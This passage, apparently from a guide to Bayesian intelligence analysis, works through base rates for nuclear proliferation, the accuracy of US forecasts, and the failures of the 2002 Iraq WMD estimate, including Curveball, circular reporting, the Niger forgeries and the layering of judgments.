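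Lists of weapons programs omit any that were never discovered, which lowers the estimated base rate. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that they may have missed some covert plants. Leaving out known cases also causes errors. One study they review counts a state as having latent capability only if it could make nuclear fuel in large plants and had no nuclear weapons. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands met the test. The share of these states that acquired weapons is zero because the definition excludes any state that did.

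Analysts can reduce these problems, though not resolve them, by writing down the reference class before they look at the signs. This makes it harder to choose one that supports a conclusion they already favor. They can also repeat the calculation with a second class. If the estimate for the pesticide plant is above 80% with both a 5% and a 10% base rate, as it is with four independent signs, the choice between them matters little. Nuclear analysts have rival counts to compare, but nobody has any for AI programs.

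### How often US analysts guessed too high or too low

The counts above rely on hindsight. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) instead examines close to 200 testable assessments that US analysts made of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Miller counted a forecast as correct if analysts gave an event more than even odds and it happened within the period they named, usually ten years, or if they gave it less than even odds and it didn't happen. Close to 80% were correct.

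The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* puts the share of correct assessments at 39% in 1957, 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. The early errors were mostly false alarms. In 1957 and 1958 analysts made 32 assessments that a state was seeking or would seek weapons, and only 14 were right. They wrongly attributed such intentions at least twice each to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. All seven were rich industrial states that could have built a bomb, and analysts seem to have treated ability as a strong sign of intent.

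They were also too sure of themselves. In those two years they expressed certainty 14 times that something was true or would happen, and they were right six times. From 1960 to 1966 they were right 29 times out of 31.

Miller compared the analysts with a method that ignored every report and gave each country the base rate for the period. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For countries that were intelligence targets, the analysts of 1957 and 1958 scored 0.520, while the base rate scored 0.243. By the 1960s the analysts scored 0.065, against 0.230 for the base rate. The base rate has a slight advantage in this comparison because nobody could have known it in advance, but the early analysts would have done better with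 almost any moderate guess.

Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from their failures, and he tested several other explanations. New spy satellites don't fit well, because they photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved for Japan and US allies in Europe. President Kennedy's greater attention to the subject doesn't fit well either, because accuracy had already risen by 1960, before he took office. Analysts also didn't simply learn to answer "no" to every question, since their predictions that states would seek weapons improved too, from 44% correct to 84%. When Miller replaced Singh and Way's list of weapons programs with Bleek's, the overall share of correct assessments fell to 75%, but the improvement remained.

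Later studies disagree about whether intelligence agencies more often overestimate or underestimate nuclear programs. Alex Bollfrass, who compared several countries' Cold War estimates in government archives, wrote in an essay for Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time. He found that since the 1960s agencies had underestimated nuclear programs ten times as often as they overestimated them, and called Iraq in 2003 a major exception. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* cites earlier research that found US forecasts generally overestimated programs and occasionally underestimated them. An older conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the US record as uneven, with errors in both directions.

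Miller and Bollfrass probably disagree partly because they scored different things. Miller mainly asked whether states wanted weapons, while Bollfrass emphasized how far their programs had got. An agency can overestimate a state's desire for a bomb and underestimate its technical progress. The period matters too, because the worst false alarms in Miller's data come from before 1960.

Analysts made both kinds of error about India. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, US intelligence agencies judged the odds better than even that India would decide to develop weapons within a few years, and estimated that it could make about a dozen by 1970. India had no such arsenal for another two decades. In 1972 the agencies put the chance of an Indian test within several years at roughly even and predicted that India would call it peaceful. They then paid less attention to India and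 gave no warning of its May 1974 test, which India did call peaceful. British analysts predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. The test came five years and four months later, so their forecast was technically correct.

A high share of correct estimates can also mean little if programs are rare. If one state in ten is running a program, an analyst who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without ever finding one. Miller's comparison with the base rate guards against this.

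### Iraq and the shifted burden of proof

Analysts of Iraq in 2002 had good reason to start from a probability well above the general rate. Iraq had produced chemical and biological weapons, used the chemical ones, and failed to account for stocks it had declared. Its nuclear program before 1991 had largely escaped international safeguards (Allison and Herzog 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). The presidential commission of 2005 accepted that it was reasonable to start from this history, but objected that the premise "hardened into a presumption" and that analysts then fitted the facts to it.

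The commissioners found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof, asking for evidence that Iraq had no weapons programs instead of evidence that it did. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commissioners that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

Bayes' rule shows the difference between starting with a high probability and refusing to revise it. If an analyst starts at 80%, or odds of 4:1, and then receives three independent reports that are each 0.4 times as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't, the odds fall to about 1:4, or 20%. An analyst who dismisses each report as disinformation effectively uses a ratio of 1 and stays at 80%. That analyst has used Iraq's history both to set the starting figure and to cancel each piece of contrary evidence,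 without making a stronger case.

Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had kept no prohibited weapons, and the agencies tended to dismiss these reports. One source said that Iraq would never admit having none, because that would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. That claim should have led the agencies to treat Iraq's evasiveness as weaker evidence of weapons. If a government without weapons would still want its neighbors to believe it had them, it too might refuse to give a clear account, so the likelihood ratio for a refusal moves towards 1.

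The presumption also affected which evidence reached the analysts. Collectors often worked from requests meant to support the accepted view, and they disparaged or didn't pursue sources who might have contradicted it. Most reports agreed with the analysts partly because of the analysts' own requests. The lack of contrary reports was weaker evidence than it seemed, because few people were looking for them.

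US policy required Iraq to prove that it had no banned weapons. A government can demand this of a state with Iraq's record and penalize it for failing. But that failure is only one more piece of evidence, and an analyst still has to ask how often a state without weapons would fail too.

### When a state's own history should count for more

A state's past is often more informative than a general rate because it forms a much narrower reference class. How much it helps depends on how well the past behavior distinguishes states that go on to build weapons from those that don't. India and Argentina both resisted international nonproliferation rules, took an interest in "peaceful" nuclear explosions and had regional rivals, but only India eventually built an arsenal. An analyst who knew only what the two had in common should have kept any estimate fairly close to the rate for similar states.

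A proven weapons program is much stronger evidence, but programs can end. Of the 17 states on Bleek's list, nine have nuclear weapons today, by Allison and Herzog's count. The other eight gave up, failed, were stopped by others, or have not finished. So knowing that a state once launched a program leaves plenty of doubt about whether it still has one.

Doubt that a known program still exists should grow with time. Suppose a state certainly had a program in 1991, and such a program has a 5% chance of ending each year. After eleven years, the chance that it has run without a break is 57%. At 10% a year it is 31%, and at 20% a year it is 9%. Inspections, sanctions and the destruction of equipment all raise the yearly chance of ending, and Iraq experienced all of them in the 1990s. The state could also restart its program, and one that has trained scientists and kept its designs can do so faster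 than a beginner. The probability that it has a program should therefore fall towards a level above the general rate.

A record of successful concealment also makes clean inspections less reassuring. Suppose a search would expose an ordinary state's hidden program 60% of the time but a skilled deceiver's only 20% of the time, and that searches never raise a false alarm. A clean search then multiplies the odds of a program by 0.4 for the ordinary state and by 0.8 for the deceiver. From a starting probability of 50%, five independent clean searches lower the probability of a program to about 1% for the ordinary state and 25% for the deceiver. Iraq's past concealment justified the slower decline, but clean inspections should still have lowered the probability.

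## Signs that share a source or a cause

Five clean searches can lower the probability of a hidden program from 50% to about 1% only if each search has an independent chance of finding something. If inspectors announce every visit and the state moves its equipment the night before, all five searches fail for the same reason, and the last four add almost no information. Signs like these are dependent evidence. They tend to appear together because they share a source or a cause, so the second adds less than the first.

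Before the 2003 war, US analysts of Iraq repeatedly treated related signs as independent. They relied on one informant's many reports, heard the same claims from several allies, went on using discredited material, and probably mistook extra photographs for extra activity.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Analysts who have already seen one sign have to weigh the next one in light of it. Write E1 and E2 for the two signs, and Bayes' rule becomes

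posterior odds = prior odds × [P(E1|H) / P(E1|I)] × [P(E2|H, E1) / P(E2|I, E1)]

To find the last ratio, an analyst works out what share of the prohibited plants that show the first sign also show the second, then divides it by the same share for innocent plants. If the signs are independent, this is the second sign's ordinary likelihood ratio.

At the pesticide plant, four independent signs, each with a ratio of 3, raised the probability of a weapons purpose from 10% to 90%. Suppose the analyst learns that one informant reported the hidden purchasing, the engineer's career and the heavy ventilation, and that only the guards appear in satellite photographs. If the informant made up one claim, he probably made up the others, so his second and third claims have a ratio of about 1.

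Signs can also be only partly dependent. Perhaps 75% of the prohibited plants with the first two signs also show the third, compared with 50% of the innocent plants with those two. The third sign then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the fourth might be similar.

| How the four signs relate | Combined ratio | Odds | Probability of prohibited purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 | 81:9 | 90% |
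| Two later signs partly dependent | 3 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 20.25 | 20.25:9 | 69% |
| Three signs from one source | 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 9 | 9:9 | 50% |

A shared innocent cause can weaken the evidence even more. Suppose the army owns 18,000 of the 90,000 innocent plants and runs them as ordinary businesses. Each sign appears at 80% of these and at only 5% of the other innocent plants, so the overall rate is still 20%. About 7,370 innocent plants would then show all four signs, compared with 144 in the earlier count, and nearly all of them would be army-owned. If the signs remain independent among prohibited plants, 1,296 of those show all four, and the probability that a plant with all four signs has a weapons purpose is 15%. That is lower than the 25% from one sign alone.

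The signs may well cluster among prohibited plants too. But even if every prohibited plant with one sign had all four, 6,000 prohibited plants and 7,370 innocent ones would have all four, so the probability that such a plant was prohibited would be 45%.

### Curveball

In October 2002 US agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had written only that it could have them. The main reason for the change was a claim that Iraq was making germ agents in mobile factories, and most of the evidence for that claim came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball.

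A foreign intelligence service brought Curveball to the agencies' attention in early 2000. It questioned him and would not let Americans do so. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that handled human sources, which circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Three other people had described mobile facilities, in one report each. The 2002 estimate attributed the judgment to multiple sources, so readers could not see how much of the evidence came from Curveball.

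A hundred reports from one informant are worth little more than his first few. Suppose an honest informant would come forward in 60% of cases where the factories exist, and a fabricator would tell the same story in 20% of cases where they don't. The first report then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A fabricator who wants to be believed will also keep talking, so the ratio is still near 3 after the hundredth report. A check that a fabricator would probably fail is worth much more. If an honest informant would pass it 90% of the time and a fabricator 30%, passing it raises the ratio to 9.

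Nobody on the American side made such checks in time. Defense HUMINT officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether the information was credible. Analysts could judge only whether the story was consistent and technically possible, and that is apparently all they meant when they called Curveball "credible" in the estimate. A lay reader would have thought they were vouching for the man himself.

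There were warnings about the source. In May 2000 an American official met him to look for signs of exposure to a germ agent. The result was unclear, but the official noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, though the foreign service had said he spoke none. In early 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service, although inclined to believe much of his story, told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

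Satellite images also contradicted him, showing a wall across the path he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. If a truthful witness would get such a detail wrong one time in twenty and a fabricator half the time, the wall should have cut the odds that he was telling the truth by a factor of ten.

In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief asked the foreign service's representative for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that his service would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the case and could not imagine that Curveball was "it".

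The argument came to a head at a CIA meeting in December 2002. An officer from the same division said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time, then dried up once he had his residence papers. The agency's biological weapons analyst defended him, and her view prevailed. A memorandum written the next day listed the reasons for believing him:

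| Reason for believing Curveball | How well it separates a true story from an invented one |
|---|---|
| His reports were detailed and technical | Poorly, since he was a chemical engineer |
| Intelligence confirmed buildings he described | Poorly, since he could have known the sites without knowing of any germ work there |
| American contractors found that his design worked | Poorly, since an engineer could describe a workable design that Iraq had never built |
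| UN inspectors had found Iraqi military papers on "mobile fermentation" | Somewhat, since the papers did not come from him, but they showed interest in the idea and not a working factory |
| A second émigré described a mobile facility loading munitions | Well if he was independent and truthful, but he withdrew his story in October 2003 |

Most of these checks confirmed things that Curveball could have known whether or not the factories existed.

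Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. The division chief said he had warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and had also warned George Tenet, its director, on the eve of the speech. Both men denied it. The presidential commission on weapons intelligence found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts to Powell.

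After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. He claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The supposed designers of the mobile factories had never heard of him. Two trailers that coalition forces found in 2003 were almost certainly for making hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The agency concluded that he had made up his reports, probably to win asylum, and withdrew them.

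### One person behind several reports

The analysts who worked on Curveball's material at least knew that it came from one man. On other subjects, analysts often could not tell whether several similar reports came from different people or from one person, because CIA reports described their sources too vaguely.

Secrecy between subject teams had a similar effect. In July 2002 a man whom the CIA described as having "good but historical access" reported that Iraq had been producing mustard and other chemical agents in 1998. He also reported on its missiles, nuclear program and biological weapons. Iraq kept these programs strictly apart, so one person was unlikely to know about all of them. But most analysts saw only the reports on their own subject, so each team could take him for a specialist. A reader comparing the teams' work could then take his claims for separate signs from different parts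 of the Iraqi state.

### Allies who share reports but not sources

When intelligence services share reports but hide where they came from, one report can return through several channels and look like independent confirmation, a problem called circular reporting. The presidential commission gave the sharing of reports as one reason Western services seemed unanimous that Iraq was a serious threat. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they had often read the same material.

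Curveball's reports gained support in this way. At a meeting in 2001, several services judged his core claims "reliable", and the CIA cited that judgment in his favor in a memorandum of December 2002. No other service is known to have had a second witness, and one declined to give details of sources who might have backed him up. Endorsements based on the same interview notes do not independently confirm what he said.

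A source can also create the loop himself by talking to several services. An Iraqi chemist who claimed to know about nerve agent production came to the CIA through a foreign service. The CIA later learned that two other services had already questioned him, and that one of them found his information about the years after 1991 not credible. If each service had passed on his story without identifying him, an analyst could have mistaken him for three defectors.

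In another case, officials used an apparent confirmation before discovering that it was circular. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. This seemed to support reports the CIA already held from another ally. In March 2003 the United States learned that France had based its initial assessment on the same forged documents that Washington had just given to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

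### Withdrawn and forged material

The Niger documents also show how hard it is to remove a bad report once others have relied on it. In October 2001 a foreign service told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 it sent what it called the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons a year, and a third report followed in March. All three reports came from that one service, though together they looked like a growing case. The CIA later concluded that they were based on forged documents.

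One independent check came in February 2002, when the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to make inquiries. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), a former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. The former prime minister also recalled that in June 1999 a businessman had pressed him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. He let the matter drop because of UN sanctions.

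A CIA reports officer thought this gave "some confirmation" of the foreign service's reporting, while an analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau thought it supported his bureau's doubts. The officer was right that Wilson's contact had not drawn on the foreign service. But the contact confirmed only that an Iraqi delegation had visited. Someone inventing a uranium contract could easily build it around a real visit, so the visit was little evidence of whether Niger had agreed to sell anything.

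The documents themselves reached the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, from an Italian journalist whose source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The State Department's analyst was suspicious at once, because one of the accompanying papers described a joint military campaign by several countries, including Iraq and Iran, against the world's major powers, and it bore the same stamp as the uranium papers. A CIA representative apparently collected copies a week later and filed them. The CIA's analysts did not ask to see them, because they thought the earlier reports already contained the text.

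President Bush referred to the uranium claim in his State of the Union address on January 28, 2003, attributing it to the British government. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents in early February and soon found they were fake. One paper gave a date as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. In early April the CIA recalled all three of the foreign service's reports.

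Some analysts then argued that other evidence remained. The Defense Intelligence Agency pointed to a Navy report that uranium for Iraq was sitting in a warehouse in Benin, and to a Somali businessman's fax about a shipment of similar size. But American officials who visited the warehouse in December 2002 had seen only bales of cotton, although they had brought no radiation detector. The fax did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger. These signs had looked meaningful mainly to readers who already believed in the sale. When analysts discard a forged document, they therefore have to reassess every sign they interpreted in light of it, as well as divide out its likelihood ratio.

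A simpler failure kept another false report in use. A source connected to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, told Defense HUMINT in early 2002 that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile germ laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged that he was making it up. Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May 2002 but never recalled the original report or attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and work out which reports it covered. By July they were using his claim again, and it went into the October estimate as apparent support for Curveball.

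It also went into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew of the notice attended the meetings to prepare the speech, but he did not realize that the claim came from this source.

Two men told false stories about mobile laboratories, and after the war the CIA found no evidence that the exile group had coached Curveball. False reports can agree without a conspiracy. Inspectors, journalists and intelligence officers had been discussing Iraq's hidden programs for years, and a source who wants asylum or influence has a reason to offer what his listeners are already looking for. Agreement between sources is weak evidence when rumor or expectation could have produced it.

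### More photographs of the same trucks

Signs can also share a cause that lies with the observer. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving goods to and from Iraqi ammunition depots at about 11 sites. Some were a type of tanker that Iraq had regularly used for chemical weapons in the late 1980s. Analysts concluded that shipments were increasing, and they based wider judgments about Iraq's stockpile and production on that conclusion.

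In 2001 and 2002, the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites in Iraq. An expanded program began in the same month that analysts started to notice the trucks, but they did not know how much the coverage had changed. Some depots, including the barracks at Al Musayyib, which was central to the case, had not been regularly photographed before, so nobody knew how many trucks normally visited them.

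Suppose trucks visit a depot one day in five. If a satellite photographs the depot ten times one season and 25 times the next, it will catch about two visits in the first season and five in the second. An analyst who counted only sightings would report that activity had more than doubled, but dividing sightings by the number of pictures gives about 20% in both seasons.

The error also makes the sites seem to confirm each other independently. If each of the 11 sites counted as a separate sign with a ratio of only 1.5, together they would multiply the odds by about 86. But one change in the satellites' schedule could produce an apparent increase at all of them, whether or not Iraq was moving chemical weapons, so the combined ratio should be close to 1.

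The commission said the extra pictures may have explained part of the apparent increase, but nobody established how much. Analysts had other reasons for suspicion, such as unusual security and freshly graded soil. After the war, imagery specialists reassessed Al Musayyib using inspections and interviews, and concluded that the activity there was ordinary maintenance and supply.

### Tracing signs to their origin

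Analysts can catch many of these errors by tracing every report to the person, document or sensor that produced it. They can then group the signs by origin, give each group one ratio, and multiply the ratios of the groups. For the pesticide plant, the informant's three claims form one group and the satellite photographs another, so the probability is 50% instead of 90%. Press reports also need to be grouped by origin, because several newspapers writing about smuggled AI chips may all be relying on one official.

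Tracing reports to a shared source is difficult because agencies have good reasons to hide their sources' identities. They could give each source a permanent number, which would show analysts that two reports came from the same person without revealing who it was. The CIA introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004, and the Defense Intelligence Agency began attaching fabrication notices to discredited reports. Neither measure solves the problem with allies, who may refuse to identify their sources for fear of leaks.

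Grouping signs by source does not reveal common causes, so analysts also have to ask what else could have produced all the signs. In the pesticide case the answer might be army ownership, which they can check. If business records show that the army has no stake in the plant, the four signs become much stronger evidence, because analysts would expect fewer than one of the 72,000 innocent plants that the army doesn't own to show all four.

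Analysts can multiply likelihood ratios when the evidence is independent. Two informants are independent if, when there is no weapons program, a false report from one doesn't make a false report from the other more likely. They may still agree often when there is a program, because both have seen it, which is why their agreement is valuable. If a customs officer in the exporting country who has never heard of the informant finds records of the hidden purchase, the analyst can add a third group of signs. With a likelihood ratio of 3, that group raises the probability of a weapons program at the pesticide plant from 50% to 75%.

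Analysts can also discount too much. If they wrongly treat three independent reports as repeats of a single report, they will put the pesticide plant at 50% when the evidence supports 90%, and may miss a real program. When they cannot find out whether the reports share a source, they can give both figures and state the assumption behind each.

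## Judgments built on earlier judgments

Analysts can trace every report to its origin and still be too sure, because they also build on one another's conclusions. One team writes that something is probably true, and the next team starts from that conclusion and leaves out the "probably". In 2005 the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction called this "layering". The Senate Intelligence Committee had described the same fault a year earlier.

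An analyst who layers may weigh every sign correctly, conclude that something is 80% likely, and then reason as if it were certain. This is a different error from treating dependent signs as independent, as when an analyst counts one informant's three claims as three signs and so gives the evidence too much weight.

### How a chain loses its doubt

Suppose one analyst judges it 80% likely that the pesticide plant contains a nerve-agent line. A colleague judges it 80% likely that the line, if there is one, has started production. Another judges it 80% likely that the state, if it has made nerve agent, has stockpiled it for war and not just produced small amounts for tests. The plant has supplied a stockpile only if all three things are true, and the probability of that is

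0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. But if each analyst treats the preceding conclusion as settled, the last paper will put the stockpile at 80%, and its readers will take a roughly even chance for a strong probability. Longer chains lose more. With five steps at 80%, the probability is 33%.

The state might also have a stockpile from another source. If there is a 20% chance of that when the chain fails, the total probability of a stockpile rises to 0.512 + 0.488 × 0.2, or about 61%. An analyst can therefore defend a figure above 51%, but only by naming the other source and estimating how likely it is.

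### How 100 tons became the minimum

The 2002 estimate on Iraq contained a chain like this. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors compared the chemical weapons Iraq declared with those they could find or trace, and the totals didn't match. In 1998 they found an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran in the 1980s than outsiders had thought, so more might be left. By 1999 US agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 metric tons of chemical agent and could make another 200 tons from precursors it had not accounted for, which are the chemicals used to make an agent.

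The agencies still gave a range of 10 to 100 tons early in 2002. In October they wrote that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year".

| Claim in October 2002 | What analysts based it on | The doubt behind it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 tons | The 1999 estimate and the missing precursors | Gaps in the records might not be hidden weapons, and Iraq might not have used the precursors |
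| Possibly as much as 500 tons | The size of the stock before 1991 and Iraq's limited means of delivering it | These set a practical ceiling and were no evidence that Iraq had come near it |
| Much of it added in the last year | Truck movements at ammunition depots | The trucks might have carried something else |

Records would often be missing both in a state that had hidden weapons and in one that had destroyed them without keeping proof. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, although the group could not account for several hundred old munitions.

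The agencies admitted in the estimate that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile, but they did not make clear that their starting figure came mostly from gaps in the accounts. In a follow-up memorandum in November 2002, they acknowledged having almost no information on the stockpile's size, composition or location. Two months later they published another estimate that repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tons, this time without "probably" in the sentence the commission quotes.

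Even analysts who doubted the figure repeated it. Specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought Iraq had not restarted production and that the stock was still within the old range. Two of them later said that the officer in charge of the estimate had deliberately left out their view. The commission rejected this accusation because the center had passed up several chances to dissent. One of the center's written edits only changed "as much as" 500 tons to "up to" 500 tons. In March 2003 the center published 500 tons as the upper limit.

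### From trucks to a production line

The claim about the last year depended on three inferences from the satellite pictures of tanker trucks. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. Because they saw so many movements, they inferred that Iraq had already distributed the weapons to its forces. From that they inferred that Iraq had restarted production within the past year.

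If each inference was 80% likely given the one before, the probability of renewed production based on the chain alone was only 51%. If there was only a 40% chance that the trucks were moving chemical weapons, and the other inferences were still 80% likely, it was 26%. Tankers can also carry water or fight fires, and the commission said analysts should have considered both possibilities.

The final inference was weak even given the agencies' own beliefs. They already thought Iraq had up to 100 tons of old chemical agent, which it could have moved around without making more.

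Analysts had concluded from the same pictures of the trucks that production had resumed and that the stockpile was growing, so the postwar reassessment removed the main support for both conclusions. A few human sources had also reported new production, but the agencies considered none of them highly reliable.

### Confidence passed between teams

Doubt can also disappear when one team relies on another team's conclusion. A senior CIA analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. They reversed course because of Curveball's reports of mobile germ factories, reasoning that if Iraq was making and hiding germ weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

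That is a fair inference if the analysts also carry over the doubt about the germ weapons. Suppose they thought a chemical program 80% likely if Iraq had a germ program and 30% likely if it did not. The probability of a chemical program is then

P(chemical) = 0.8 × P(germ) + 0.3 × [1 − P(germ)]

With the germ program at 95%, this gives a chemical figure of about 78%. If the chemical analysts had known how much of the germ case came from one unvetted man, and had put the germ program at 50%, they would have got 55%. If they had written the link down, they would also have known to lower the chemical figure each time new doubts about Curveball arose.

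The nuclear judgment developed similarly, over a longer period. In 1997 a joint committee of nuclear analysts wrote that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had begun, and could not say whether the five to seven years had already started. Later analysts inherited the expectation that Iraq would rebuild its program. According to Kerr and colleagues, the failure to question such assumptions helped turn heavily qualified judgments into accepted fact.

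Editing removed more of the doubt. In May 2002 the White House had asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, and the National Intelligence Council drafted it separately from the classified estimate. When officials reconciled the two, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the main judgments. The classified estimate did include an admission that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than before the Gulf War, but it came on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

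Because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, analysts had leaned towards the worst case. Readers didn't know this either. The CIA had been more open in a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al Qaeda, where it began by warning that its approach to looking for links was "purposefully aggressive".

### A majority that agreed for opposite reasons

A vote among agencies can also hide doubts about the evidence. In the October 2002 estimate, every participating agency except the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons program. But the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached this conclusion without the aluminum tubes, which they took for centrifuge parts. The Energy Department, which thought the tubes were probably for rockets, reached the same conclusion from the other evidence.

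| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq reviving its program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | No | No | Not on the evidence (at most a limited effort) |

A reader who believed the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would not have had enough reason to accept the conclusion. Both agencies were counted in the majority, and the phrase "most agencies believe" hid their disagreement. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because judges on a panel can agree on a verdict while a majority of them rejects each argument for it. More agencies did accept the tubes argument than rejected it, since two others sided with the CIA, but that count gave the Energy Department's view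 no extra weight despite its expertise on centrifuges.

The other evidence was thin. Besides trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, Iraq had brought some nuclear scientists back together and put up buildings at a suspect site. The sources who reported the magnet purchases said the magnets were probably for missiles. The Energy Department also counted the reports of uranium from Africa as evidence, though no other agency gave them much weight.

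The public version of the estimate hid a different disagreement. Most agencies judged that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to spread biological agents, while the Air Force's intelligence director thought Iraq was building them mainly for reconnaissance. The classified text named the Air Force as the dissenter, but the public version referred only to what "most analysts" believed. After the war, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had designed the drones to deliver biological agents.

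The commission thought setting out each agency's reasoning might have exposed the contradiction over the nuclear program. One allied service already prints each agency's view wherever they differ. The Americans also had a specialist committee for nuclear disputes, but despite several attempts to meet about the tubes, it did not do so in the weeks before the estimate. The agencies had about three weeks to produce the estimate and settled its text in a single long session.

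### Would better analysis have reversed the verdict?

The officials who oversaw the estimate told the commission that more time would not have changed the estimate's conclusions. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a broader argument in a 2006 article, *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, and a 2010 book, *Why Intelligence Fails*. He accepted that the analysts had made many mistakes, but argued that correcting them would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. He thought that, given Iraq's record, even a careful analyst would have found hidden weapons the most plausible explanation of its behavior.

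Bayes' rule supports part of this argument. Suppose Iraq's record alone justified a 75% probability that it had some prohibited weapons, or odds of 3:1. Further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the odds to 30:1, or about 97%. An analyst who then learned that this evidence was worthless would have to divide the odds by 10, which returns the probability to 75%. Lowering it below 50% would take evidence that Iraq had no such weapons, with a combined likelihood ratio below one third.

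The commission largely agreed with Jervis about the starting point. It judged that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been wrong, but "far more defensible". It also doubted that closer study of Iraqi politics would have changed the result, because the regional specialists shared the weapons analysts' assumptions about Saddam. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau had discussed with other senior officials whether Iraq might have disarmed and Saddam might be bluffing, out of pride or to deter his enemies. They rejected the idea because they could not see why he would not prove to the inspectors that he had disarmed.

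Better spies might not have settled the question either. Some of Saddam's decisions to destroy weapons and stop work were known only to a few of his advisers. Iraqi generals believed there was a plan to use chemical weapons, although they knew nothing about it themselves. One senior official told investigators that he had not been sure whether to believe Saddam's denials, because the Americans seemed so certain. A spy among these men could have sincerely confirmed the agencies' mistaken belief.

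Kerr and colleagues, who reviewed the work for the CIA, called the analysis "understandable and explainable" but also seriously flawed. They thought that if people assumed a secretive government was lying, it would find it extremely difficult to prove to them that it had no weapons. But they found that the agencies had forecast the tribal and ethnic reactions in postwar Iraq well, with little hard information and a lot of regional expertise. The agencies had kept this work separate from the weapons analysis.

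The opposing view is that sound analysis could have gone further than lowering confidence. The commission wrote that someone who knew Iraqi politics well might at least have asked whether Saddam was bluffing, or had suspended his programs until sanctions ended, and that these questions could have led closer to the truth. There was evidence for these possibilities. Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that in the mid-to-late 1990s UN inspectors began to doubt that Iraq still had banned stocks. American analysts assumed that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were, though they had little new information to contradict it. Even so, Laipson thinks it would have been "startlingly counterintuitive" for the analysts to argue that Saddam's government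 had been pacified.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In 2002 the agencies made several separate claims about Iraq, and they had made an earlier version of each before they had the evidence from the tubes, the trucks and Curveball.

| Subject | Earlier judgment | October 2002 | Found after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | No major steps to revive it (December 2000) | Revived | Not revived after 1991 |
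| Chemical production | No evidence of large-scale production (2001) | Restarted | No credible sign of it after 1991 |
| Chemical stocks | 10 to 100 tons | Probably 100 to 500 tons | A few old munitions |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could have them (late 1990s) | Iraq has them | No stocks |

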